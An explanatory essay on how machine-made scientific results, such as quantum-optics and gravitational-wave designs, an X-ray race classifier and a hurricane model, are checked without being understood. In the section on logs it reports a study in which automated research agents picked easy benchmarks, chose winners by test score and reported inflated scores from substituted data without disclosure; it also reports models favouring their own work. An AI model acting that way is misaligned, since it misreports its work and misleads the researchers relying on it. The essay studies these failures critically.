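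A program given data from only the first few hours of growth in the flask might fit the law dx/dt = x. When the flask is 1% full, this law gives a rate of 0.01, close to the true rate of 0.0099. When the flask is 90% full, it gives 0.9, ten times the true rate of 0.09. No change of variables can turn this law into the true one, because a change of variables preserves every resting state, and the true law has one at x = 1 while dx/dt = x has none above zero. Comparing resting states, and how fast a system returns to them, can therefore expose some shortcuts even when nobody can interpret the variables.

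The Othello network's shortcut loses information in another way. If a network treats two boards as the same because they allow the same moves, it cannot later recover which player has more pieces. Vafa and colleagues tested this and two other properties of the board, and found that networks with better scores on the probe also tended to learn to predict these properties better, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97.

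Relabelings and shortcuts can be equally accurate on the original data, so tests under changed conditions are important for checking a finding. Whether a difference in concepts is harmless can also depend on how widely people intend to apply the result. In the coordinates that Fu and colleagues supplied, the Hamiltonian and the Lagrangian were interchangeable for a spring, but only the Lagrangian still worked for a relativistic spring.

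### Do better models end up with the same concepts?

Accurate models can in principle use infinitely many different sets of variables, but training might lead them all to use similar ones. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their data or design. If it holds for scientific models, two discovery systems are less likely to end up with unrelated concepts.

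*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence from science that models converge on similar representations. It compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins by giving different models the same structures and checking whether neighbors in one model's internal representation were also neighbors in another's. The representations of models that read a molecule as a string of text partly matched those of models that read the positions of its atoms. Among materials models, those that predicted energy more accurately also had representations more similar to the best model's. The representations needed a similar number of dimensions across models, about 5 for a set of small molecules and about 10 for a more varied set of materials.

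In *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion from some closely related models. They conclude that each of the four networks they studied represents chemistry in its own way, even though the networks have comparable accuracy. The networks predict energies and forces in collections of atoms, and the researchers measured how well a weighted sum of one network's internal numbers could reproduce another's. The average error, where 0 means perfect reconstruction and 1 usually means failure, was 0.66 with one formula for all the data and 0.37 with a separate formula for each small neighborhood.

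The first of these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because expressing the same information in a different variable can also produce a large error. For populations spread evenly between 10% and 100% of the flask's capacity, the best straight-line prediction of u from x has an error of 0.54 on the same scale, although the two variables contain identical information. Fitting separate formulas to small neighborhoods largely removes this problem, so the 0.37 is better evidence that the networks keep different information.

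How researchers measure similarity also matters for general-purpose models. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks share nothing real. Larger networks have more numbers that can match by chance and more layers to search for the best match. The researchers estimated the effect of chance by shuffling the pairings of images and captions, then corrected for it. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between language ability and one standard measure of overall similarity from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on shared neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that capable models are increasingly similar in which things they represent as alike, but not in how far apart they place things.

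Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think this goes too far. They trace at least part of the drop to correcting only the best match among all layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, overall similarity still tended to rise with the size of the language model, so they consider the question open. They say studies of the same models often disagree because some use stricter standards of similarity than others. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that some of the measured agreement may come from accidental correlations and not from a shared reality.

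Even if models converged strongly, much of the translation problem would remain. These studies compare machines with one another, not with human science. Two models can also represent the same molecules as similar without sharing any variables, much as flasks that are similarly full have similar values of x and also similar values of u.

Agreement between models also does not guarantee that they are right. Edamadaka and colleagues tested materials models on large molecules unlike those in their training data. Nearly all the models performed poorly, and their representations contained almost identical information. They had converged on a description that left out important features of the molecules.

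## Cases in which machine results worked before anyone understood them

Several machines have produced results that passed testing before anyone could explain them. Researchers explained some of these results within days and are still trying to explain others. The best-documented examples come from the physicist Mario Krenn, whose programs design experiments with light.

### MELVIN's quantum experiments

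In late 2013, Krenn and other physicists in Vienna wanted to entangle three photons (particles of light) in a new way. Entangled photons share a single quantum state, so measuring one affects the results of measuring the others. In earlier experiments of this type, each photon had two possible values, 0 or 1. The team wanted each photon to have three possible values, 0, 1 or 2, with all three photons matching when measured. According to Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*, the physicists spent weeks at blackboards, and every design failed.

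Krenn then wrote MELVIN, a program that assembles experiments at random. In *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (2015), Krenn, Malik and colleagues gave it two crystals that each emit a pair of entangled photons, and standard laboratory parts such as beam splitters, prisms and holograms. MELVIN placed the parts in up to six light paths, which allows about 10¹⁵ arrangements. It calculated the photons' final state with algebra and kept an arrangement if the state met the team's criteria. It simplified the arrangements it kept and could store them as new parts for later searches. In about 150 hours on a notebook computer, it found 51 experiments for different kinds of entanglement, including the one the team had been looking for.

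One of MELVIN's results seemed impossible. The photons from each crystal were entangled in three dimensions, meaning that their entanglement involved three values. Krenn expected two such pairs to give at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but one design reached ten, and he first thought the program had a bug. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020) reports that the ten-dimensional result was the only exception among 21 types of entanglement that the program found in roughly 50,000 processor-hours.

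The explanation was a technique from the early 1990s, in which physicists lined up two crystals so that photons from either one followed exactly the same paths. Nobody can then tell which crystal a pair came from, and the two possibilities interfere like waves. If each crystal alone emits 1,000 pairs a second, the two together can emit 4,000 or none, depending on a tiny change in the length of a path. The technique was not among MELVIN's parts, and Krenn's team had not known about it. The program had put its crystals inside an interferometer, a device that splits light and recombines it, and this arrangement worked like a setup with more than two crystals.

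Krenn's group needed days or even weeks to decipher MELVIN's designs. Krenn adds "if we understood them at all" in the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026), so some of the group's machine-made designs may never have been explained. Once the group understood the ten-dimensional design, it could apply the idea to many other experiments. Physicists built the three-valued design more than three years after MELVIN found it. A team in China later put a related four-crystal experiment on a single chip and collected data for more than 16 hours.

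### An entanglement design that "must be wrong"

By 2021, Krenn's group was using PyTheus, a program that adjusts numbers gradually instead of trying random arrangements. *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2022) represents an experiment as points joined by lines. In the basic version, each point is a photon's path and each line is a source that sends a pair of photons into two paths. PyTheus starts with a very general network, changes the strengths of the lines to bring the resulting quantum state closer to the target, and looks for a solution with few lines.

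One target was entanglement swapping, a way to entangle two photons that have never interacted. The standard method, which Anton Zeilinger and colleagues proposed in 1993, starts with two entangled pairs. A joint measurement on one photon from each pair entangles the other two. When Sören Arlt, a student of Krenn's, used the program to look for the best way to do this, the result looked nothing like the 1993 design. Krenn told Quanta Magazine that he "was convinced that it must be wrong."

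A separate mathematical analysis showed that the design would work. It borrows from multiphoton interference, a different area of optics, and is simpler than the standard method. Four sources each emit an ordinary, unentangled pair, and their outputs overlap on four paths. Two different sources can fire together in six ways, but only two of these put exactly one photon on each path:

| Sources that fire | Photons on paths 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Polarization on paths 1 and 4 |
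|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Both vertical |
| 3 and 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Both horizontal |
| 1 and 3 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | Not counted |
| 1 and 4 | 1, 0, 2, 1 | Not counted |
| 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 0, 1 | Not counted |
| 2 and 4 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | Not counted |

When all four detectors click, either sources 1 and 2 fired or sources 3 and 4 did. Nothing in the setup reveals which pair fired, so the photons on paths 1 and 4 are in both states at once and are therefore entangled.

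Wang, Hou and colleagues built the experiment at Nanjing University (*Entangling independent particles by path identity*, 2024). They measured a quantity that cannot exceed 2 if each photon's measurement results are fixed in advance and nothing passes between the photons. They got 2.27 ± 0.08, more than three standard deviations above that limit. The photons' state matched the intended one with a score of 0.868, where 1 is a perfect match and anything above 0.5 indicates entanglement. A variation that detects only one of the two helper photons also worked, but with a lower score of 0.614. Krenn co-authored the study, so it is not an entirely independent confirmation, but it tested the design with real photons.

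### Gravitational-wave detectors

Rana Adhikari, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), wanted to use Krenn's approach on a much larger instrument, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO), which detects ripples in space-time from events such as colliding black holes. LIGO splits a laser beam, sends the halves down two four-kilometer arms and compares them when they return. A passing wave changes the length of an arm by less than the width of a proton.

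In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a computer to search for better detector layouts. Ten mirrors and beam splitters allow more than 100 million layouts, too many to optimize one at a time. The researchers therefore designed a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter or a one-way device surrounded by four mirrors. Lasers and other light sources feed the grid from three sides, and a detector sits on the fourth. A program can effectively remove a mirror by gradually making it fully transparent, so it can choose a layout by adjusting numbers, up to 187 for a three-by-three grid. According to Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, the grid contains every known type of interferometer as a special case.

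The search program, Urania, began with thousands of grids, many with entirely random settings. It ran 1,000 searches in parallel, each changing a grid's settings in the direction that improved its simulated sensitivity, and penalized designs with dangerous amounts of laser power. Meanwhile, other processes removed parts that made no difference. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, and the designs improved in sudden jumps.

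When the simulator calculated sensitivity at too few frequencies, Urania found useless designs that were extremely sensitive at exactly those frequencies. Better data would expose this kind of shortcut, and the researchers removed it by testing at 100 frequencies.

For comparison, the researchers optimized the settings of LIGO Voyager, a planned upgrade, for each target. A design could then outperform it only by having a better layout.

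| Target | Frequencies (hertz) | Better designs | Largest gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-purpose detector | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3 times |

(The designs in the table add up to 59, although the researchers usually give the total as 50.)

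A detector that is twice as sensitive can detect events twice as far away, so it covers eight times the volume of space. For neutron-star mergers, the average sensitivity gain across the band was 4.1 times, which Krenn and colleagues translate into 68.7 times as many observable events. A later conference abstract for *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* gives a gain in volume of up to 50 times. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that LIGO would have been 10–15% more sensitive if its designers had thought of the machine's idea. That would have increased the volume by about a third to a half.

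All these gains are simulated, and nobody has built a full-scale detector to any of the designs. The main results include quantum noise and laser noise but leave out two other important sources, ground vibrations and thermal noise (the jiggling of warm mirrors). Krenn and colleagues calculated that thermal noise from mirror coatings was unacceptably high in their simplified designs. They reduced it by raising the minimum distance between mirrors from 10 centimeters to 5 meters. The all-purpose design would still need better coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies. Caltech Experimental Gravity instead says the noise model includes coating noise and leaves out laser noise. It also lists other omissions, including alignment errors and the gravity of moving ground. A later system, *ADAPT for Science* (2026), still scores its designs on quantum and laser noise alone.

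It is also uncertain whether the detectors could be manufactured accurately enough. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) notes that changing a single setting in the simulations can alter a detector's quality by several orders of magnitude. Operators could correct many errors by adjusting the lasers, but some beam splitters would have to be accurate to about 0.1%.

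### The months spent finding the trick

Adhikari said the first designs "looked like alien things," with no symmetry or beauty. Even after the team simplified them, it needed months to work out what the machine was doing. One design sent light around an extra three-kilometer ring before it reached the detector. The team concluded that the design probably used a principle that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

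The principle reduces quantum noise. The photons in a laser beam arrive unevenly, which blurs the measurement and also jostles the mirrors, because brighter light pushes them slightly farther. This movement changes the distance the light travels, so the errors in distance are related to the fluctuations in brightness. An extra cavity can combine the two so that they largely cancel.

The researchers tested their explanations by changing the simulated designs. When they removed the optics between the arms and the detector, most of the designs they examined responded to gravitational waves just as a conventional interferometer does, although feeding lasers into the arms from the side makes these designs look radical. In the supernova design, they made the mirrors infinitely heavy so that light could no longer push them. The signal became about a thousand times weaker, which showed that the moving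 mirrors had been amplifying it. Physicists already knew this effect as an optical spring, but this design used it in a new way.

Making a design understandable could also make it worse. Krenn and colleagues gave up half the sensitivity of the neutron-star design to get a simpler version they could explain. If that loss applies across the whole band, the simpler version would observe about 9 times the baseline's volume, compared with 69 times for the original.

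Parts of the explanation remain unsettled. Krenn and colleagues attribute the all-purpose design's improvement mainly to the noise cancellation described above. Caltech Experimental Gravity instead credits an arrangement that widens the detector's frequency range by offsetting an effect of the arms. The two accounts may describe different designs or different parts of the same one. The preprint explains three designs in detail, but according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, many of the machine's tricks are still "completely alien" to the researchers. The team has published its designs as a "Detector Zoo" so that others can study them.

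### Recognizing race from X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image-recognition networks on medical scans labeled with patients' self-reported race. The networks learned to tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists normally cannot do, and this success was itself a cause for concern.

Each network's score is how often it ranks a patient from a given group above a patient from outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The networks scored 0.91–0.99 on X-rays, 0.87–0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. They stayed accurate on images from other hospitals, so they had not simply memorized the quirks of one hospital's equipment.

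The researchers then tested the obvious explanations. Body-mass index alone gave a score of only 0.55, while breast density and the pattern of diseases each gave 0.61. No single part of the body was essential. The networks could still recognize race after filters had removed so much of the image that people could barely tell it was an X-ray.

Two years later, William Lotter (2024) offered a partial explanation in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias*. Using two large collections of chest X-rays, Lotter showed that the way hospitals take and process the images affects what such networks predict. If these practices differ between groups of patients in similar ways at many hospitals, a network could use the differences to recognize race and still pass a test at a new hospital. Race recognition would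 then depend partly on how hospitals image patients rather than on the patients' anatomy. Lotter also found that adjusting for the technical differences reduced networks' known tendency to miss disease more often in some groups.

Lotter's result doesn't explain everything, and he expects many factors contribute. Nobody has a full list of the cues or knows how much each one matters. This is important because a network trained to diagnose disease could pick up the same cues without anyone noticing.

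### Google DeepMind's hurricane model

WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) dates AI weather models to around 2022 and calls the 2025 hurricane season their coming of age. Conventional models calculate the weather from equations for air, heat and moisture, whereas Google DeepMind's model learns to predict it from past weather.

When the company released the model's forecasts in June 2025, it said it had trained the model on a reconstruction of past global weather and records of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones from the previous 45 years. The model produces 50 possible futures, up to 15 days ahead. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* by Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) describes its basic method. The network uses two recent states of the atmosphere to predict the state six hours later, then uses that prediction to make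 the next one. It also receives 32 random numbers, and different numbers produce different futures.

Training reduces a score that rewards forecasts for being close to what happened and for showing an honest amount of uncertainty. If xᵢ and xⱼ are values from the forecasts and y is what happened, the score is

$$\text{score} = \text{average of } |x_i - y| \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{average of } |x_i - x_j|$$

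If the wind reaches 40 meters per second, two forecasts of 50 give a score of 10, and two forecasts of 40 give a perfect score of 0. One forecast of 30 and one of 50 give 10 − 5 = 5, which is better than 10 because the spread shows that the outcome was uncertain. Training applies this score to each place separately, but Alet and colleagues found that the model also learned how the weather in different places varies together.

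Forecasters judge a storm track forecast by the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions. By September 6, 2026, the model had predicted tracks more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts that season, by as much as 30% at five days, according to the meteorologist Michael Lowry in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). It predicted storm strength about as well as the official forecasts. On average, its three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026).

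*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October, Google DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would head for the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first predicted southeastern Louisiana. Isaias was the first Atlantic hurricane of the season, so Lowry's September comparison cannot have included any Atlantic hurricanes, though it may have included some from the eastern Pacific. The comparison also does not fully separate the model from human forecasters, because the center has used the model in its official forecasts since 2025. The forecasters could see the model's predictions, but their own were still less accurate on average, presumably because they combined the model's predictions with less accurate sources.

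The model's output is easy to read because it consists of ordinary quantities such as wind speed and storm position. But it doesn't include reasons, so a forecaster can see that the model predicts a storm will turn east without seeing which feature of the atmosphere led to that prediction.

Tests on other AI weather models give some indirect evidence about Google DeepMind's. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2024) gave Huawei's Pangu-Weather situations unlike any in its training data. Consistent with standard physics, it predicted that a weak patch of low pressure would fade, that a stronger one would grow into a hurricane, and that no hurricane would form without moisture in the air. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all strong hurricanes from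 another model's training data. The model then failed to predict the strongest storms, but it could predict them if its training data included similar ones from a different ocean. Such models therefore seem to learn real regularities, but they may be least reliable for storms stronger than any on record.

### Why some results were easier to explain

MELVIN, PyTheus and Urania could only rearrange physics that people had already written into a simulator. If a design worked there, known equations had to explain why, even if the explanation took a long time to find. People could also remove one part of a design at a time and see what changed. These machines used only standard variables and departed from human science by combining known ideas in unfamiliar ways.

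Physicists disagree about how much credit such combinations deserve. In Scientific American, Eric Cavalcanti of Griffith University said the algorithms were still far from having truly new ideas or concepts. Aephraim Steinberg of the University of Toronto said that, as far as he knew, nobody had thought of MELVIN's generalization in the decades since the original experiments. Both can be right, because a new use of a known principle can be valuable without being a new concept.

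The X-ray and hurricane networks learned from data, so the patterns they use may have no name in human science. Lotter made progress on the X-ray network without having to translate its internal variables, by studying how hospitals had produced the images and how changing the images affected the predictions. No one has yet found a human concept that explains the hurricane model's advantage. The dark matter formula is an intermediate case, because people can read it but cannot derive it from physics.

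Even when an explanation exists, people may not have time to find it. Urania produced dozens of designs, and a team of specialists needed months to understand a single trick. Klimesch and Krenn argue in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* that scientists will need new tools to interpret such designs.

The best-understood results are not always the best-tested ones. Physicists can explain the main detector designs fairly well, but the designs have been tested only in a simulator that leaves out known sources of noise. Nobody can fully explain the hurricane model, but forecasters test it against real storms every season. They find out within days whether a predicted track was right, whereas a mistake in a detector's design might not show up until after years of construction.

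## Checking a finding without understanding it

Few findings get as quick and clear a test as a hurricane forecast. Scientists usually combine several weaker checks, listed here roughly in order from whether a finding predicts well to whether it has to be true:

| Check | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data of the same kind | A formula that fits only the noise in its original data | A shortcut that also works on the new data |
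| Changed conditions | A shortcut | A failure under conditions nobody tried |
| Units and limiting cases | An impossible formula, or one with a missing quantity | A wrong formula that behaves sensibly at the limits |
| Derivation from accepted theory | A formula that fits by coincidence | A mistake in the theory |
| Independent reanalysis | A mistake in calculation or interpretation | A fault in the data |
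| Physical replication | A fault in one laboratory's samples or instruments | An error that both laboratories share |
| Formal proof | A gap in a mathematical argument | A statement that does not mean what people intended |

People can run all of these checks without knowing how the machine reached its result, but some require knowing what its variables mean.

### Fresh data and changed conditions

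The simplest check is to see how well a finding predicts data the system has not used. A system that tries many formulas can pass this check by luck. Suppose a useless formula has a 5% chance of passing. If the system tries 20 useless formulas, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If it tries 500, about 25 will pass. A second set of fresh data, used only once, would cut those 25 to about one. People therefore need to know both how many formulas the system tried and how well the best one performed.

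More data of the same kind cannot expose every shortcut. More orbits would not have revealed the orbit network's failure on forces. Changing the range of the data, the instruments or the task is a harder test, but people may not think of the change that would expose the shortcut. For example, testing the race-recognition networks at other hospitals did not reveal that such networks can rely on how the X-rays were taken and processed.

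### Units and limiting cases

Suppose a machine studies pendulums of different lengths and finds that one full swing takes T = 2.006√L, with T in seconds and L in meters. The formula fits every small swing on Earth. But for the units to match, the constant 2.006 must be in seconds per square root of a meter, which suggests that it contains a quantity the machine has left out. The full formula is T = 2π√(L/g), where g is the strength of gravity. On Earth g is 9.81 m/s², which makes 2π/√g equal to 2.006. The machine's formula fails on the Moon, where g is 1.62 m/s² and a one-meter pendulum takes 4.9 seconds instead of 2.0.

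This check is weaker for formulas with many fitted constants, because each constant can have whatever units make the equation balance. The dark matter formula has seven fitted constants.

A limiting case is an extreme situation where people already know the answer, such as an empty flask, in which no bacteria can grow. A formula can give the right answer there and still be wrong elsewhere. The standard formula for a pendulum's period has the right units and is exact in the limit of tiny swings, but when the arm swings out to 90 degrees from vertical, the true period is 18% longer than the formula predicts.

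Both checks are hard to apply to learned variables. A neural state variable has no known units, and nobody knows what should happen when it reaches zero. Huang, Cho and Chen partly got around this by turning resting states back into pictures.

### Derivation from accepted theory

*Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that checks whether a formula follows from known principles. AI-Descartes first uses symbolic regression to find several formulas that fit the data. Then a theorem prover, a program that searches for logical derivations, tries to derive each formula from axioms that people supply. If the prover fails, the system estimates how far the formula is from one that does follow from the axioms.

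The researchers tried this on Kepler's third law. Their axioms describe two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂, a distance d apart, which circle their common center of mass. The second body is at a distance d₂ from that center, where d₂ = m₁d/(m₁ + m₂). Gravity supplies the force that keeps it on its circle:

$$\frac{G m_1 m_2}{d^2} = m_2\, d_2\, \omega^2$$

Here G is the gravitational constant and ω is the speed of rotation. Substituting for d₂ and using p = 2π/ω for the period gives

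$$p = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{d^3}{G(m_1+m_2)}}$$

Data on the planets alone would hardly show that an orbit's period depends on both masses. Jupiter is the heaviest planet, but the Sun is about 1,047 times as heavy, so leaving out Jupiter's mass changes its predicted period by only 0.05%. For two stars of equal mass, the same omission makes the predicted period 41% too long. A derivation can therefore support the right formula when the data barely distinguish it from a wrong one. Cornelio and colleagues found that derivation helped to identify laws from only a few data points. They also applied the method to the slowing of moving clocks in Einstein's theory of relativity and to the way gases stick to surfaces.

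The check is only as reliable as the axioms. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and Newton's theory leaves 43 arcseconds of this turning per century unexplained. A machine that had found a formula for the extra turning in 1880 could not have derived it from Newton's laws, because the explanation needed a new theory of gravity. A formula that can't be derived may therefore be a mistake or a major discovery. The axioms must also include the formula's variables, so a finding stated in non-standard variables would need translating first.

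### How scientists graded Kosmos

In an independent reanalysis, someone else analyzes the same data to see whether they reach the same result. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report such a test of the system of the same name, built by the company Edison Scientific.

Kosmos starts with a dataset and a broad question from a scientist. In each cycle, it launches up to ten tasks, in which AI agents write analysis code or read papers. It adds summaries of the results to a shared record, called a world model, which it uses to choose the next tasks. A run lasts up to 12 hours and involves an average of 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Kosmos then writes three or four reports in which every statement cites code or a paper.

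The researchers took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check them without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The scientists redid the data analyses with their own code and did their own literature searches. For statements that combined or interpreted results, they judged only whether the conclusion was reasonable in its context.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
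|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis and interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

(Mitchener and colleagues give only the percentages and the total of 102. The other counts are the only ones that match them.)

With only 19 statements, the true accuracy for synthesis could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The errors were of different kinds. In one data analysis, an agent mixed up the values for some mice, which made a weak correlation look very strong. In one interpretation, the scientist disputed the conclusion but not the numbers. Kosmos had found that polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of brain fats in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm, and it treated the difference as an adaptation to cold. The scientist objected that untreated mice fell in between, at 30.6%, and that such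 a small difference might not affect the brain.

Kosmos also tends to invent unusual measures, which Mitchener and colleagues describe as often statistically sound but hard to interpret. These measures are a mild form of conceptual drift, and reanalysis is poorly suited to catching it because a scientist can recompute a measure and get the same number without learning whether it means anything. The 85.5% figure also doesn't measure whether the analyses were worth doing.

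Some checks are more independent than others. One of Kosmos's findings was that aging neurons in a vulnerable part of the mouse brain make less of the proteins that keep an "eat me" signal hidden from immune cells. The researchers found the same pattern in another group's data, though the effect was smaller. They also asked Kosmos's own data-analysis agent to confirm the claim several times. The other group's data are better evidence because an agent that has made a mistake once may well repeat it.

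A model asked to judge its own work may also favor it. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The test covered only one organization's tasks, but it is a good reason to have a person or a different model review a finding, ideally without knowing who produced it.

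### What the logs show that the paper leaves out

A finished paper may not reveal how many experiments the system ran before it chose one to report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied this problem in two open-source systems that write machine-learning papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that the systems could not have seen it in training. Each example was a string of colored shapes, and a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles, determined whether the string was acceptable. The researchers then tested for four failures:

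| Possible failure | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks (standard datasets for comparing methods) | Offer 20 datasets of varying difficulty under disguised names | Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of runs. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest level when it could see earlier best scores, and 18% when it could not. |
| Training on the test data | Flip 20% or 30% of the answers at random, so that an honest score cannot go much above 80% or 70% | Neither system did this, but both sometimes substituted their own data or used only part of the dataset. |
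| Reporting only the more flattering score | Offer two equally valid scores and add errors that lower one more than the other | Neither system seemed to do this, but the order of the scores in the instructions affected which ones Agent Laboratory reported. |
| Choosing the winner by its test score | Reverse the test scores of five candidate projects | The AI Scientist v2 chose the project with the worst training results 49% of the time, up from 0%. Agent Laboratory did so 10% of the time, up from 1%. |

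The most basic check is to test a finding on fresh data. A system undermines this check when it chooses a winner by its test score, because the test data are then no longer fresh. Substituted data were also a serious problem with the AI Scientist v2. It reported scores of 97% to 100% in four runs where the scores should have been about 70% or 80%, and its papers did not always disclose the substitution.

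The researchers then measured how well an auditor could detect the four failures. For each failure, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it, and had a language model (a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash) judge them.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty projects flagged | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

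The auditor did little better than chance when it had only the paper. Accuracy improved most for training on test data, rising from 45.5% to 80.0%. But the researchers had planted those faults by hand because neither system had committed them, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

The false alarm rate would also matter more in practice than in the study. If one project in ten contained a particular fault, this auditor would flag about 35 of every 100 projects, and only about 8 of those would have the fault. Newer models may do better. In any case, an auditor doesn't need to understand a result to discover from the logs that a system chose it as the best of 50, so logs are particularly useful for findings in unfamiliar terms. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for research that AI systems carry out alone.

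### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known dispute over automated checking concerns the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory at Berkeley. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

Calculations had predicted that the targets would be stable or nearly stable. Models trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each one. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then measured how each sample scattered X-rays, which gives a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software identified the compounds and checked the result by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of a crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. If the target made up less than half of the sample, another program proposed a new recipe.

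The weak point was the difference between ordered and disordered crystals. In an ordered crystal, two metals occupy separate positions in a repeating arrangement, while in a disordered crystal they share the same positions at random. The database of predicted compounds contained only ordered ones, although disorder is common in real materials.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reexamined the X-ray data. They looked most closely at 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, two of which had needed human help. They found at least one of four errors in 35 of them:

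| Error | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the predicted order, and a disordered version already known | 24 |
| A very poor fit to the X-ray pattern | 18 |
| A fit that used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| A compound that was already known | 3 |

"Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis" (Leeman et al., 2024) concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs, and they acknowledge that their fits could be improved.

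One of the disputed compounds contains lead, tin, antimony and oxygen. The predicted ordered version and a known disordered version have almost identical X-ray patterns, because X-rays scatter from electrons and barely distinguish a tin atom, which has 50, from an antimony atom, which has 51. Leeman and colleagues could explain the sample's pattern with the known compound and some tin oxide.

A closed loop can confirm its own mistake in such a case:

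1. The database predicts an ordered compound, and software calculates the X-ray pattern it should have.
2. The robots make the known disordered compound, which has nearly the same pattern.
3. The software compares the sample with the predicted compound and finds a match.
4. Refinement starts from the predicted structure and also gives a good fit.
5. The laboratory records a success and stops looking for a better recipe.

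The agreement between these steps adds little evidence, because they all assume that the atoms are ordered. The mistake could also affect later experiments. The A-Lab records the reactions it has observed and skips recipes whose outcomes it infers from them, which can cut the number of recipes to test by up to 80%. A misidentified product in that record could lead it to skip recipes it should have tested.

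People can break this circle by looking for a feature that only the predicted compound would have. For Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide of magnesium and nickel, the ordered version should produce a peak at about 21.1 degrees, and the measured pattern has none. A second check is the size of the crystal's repeating unit, which is 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide, 4.172 in pure nickel oxide and 4.203 in the sample. The sample's value is about a quarter of the way from the first oxide to the second, as expected for a random mixture with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. Chemists had studied such mixtures for years. The mistake was partly human, since people had reground and reheated the sample and the team had fitted it with a disordered structure.

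Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied to the first criticisms in December 2023 with additional data, arguing that it confirmed the compounds. According to Chemistry World (2024), Ceder accepted that a person could do a better refinement but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

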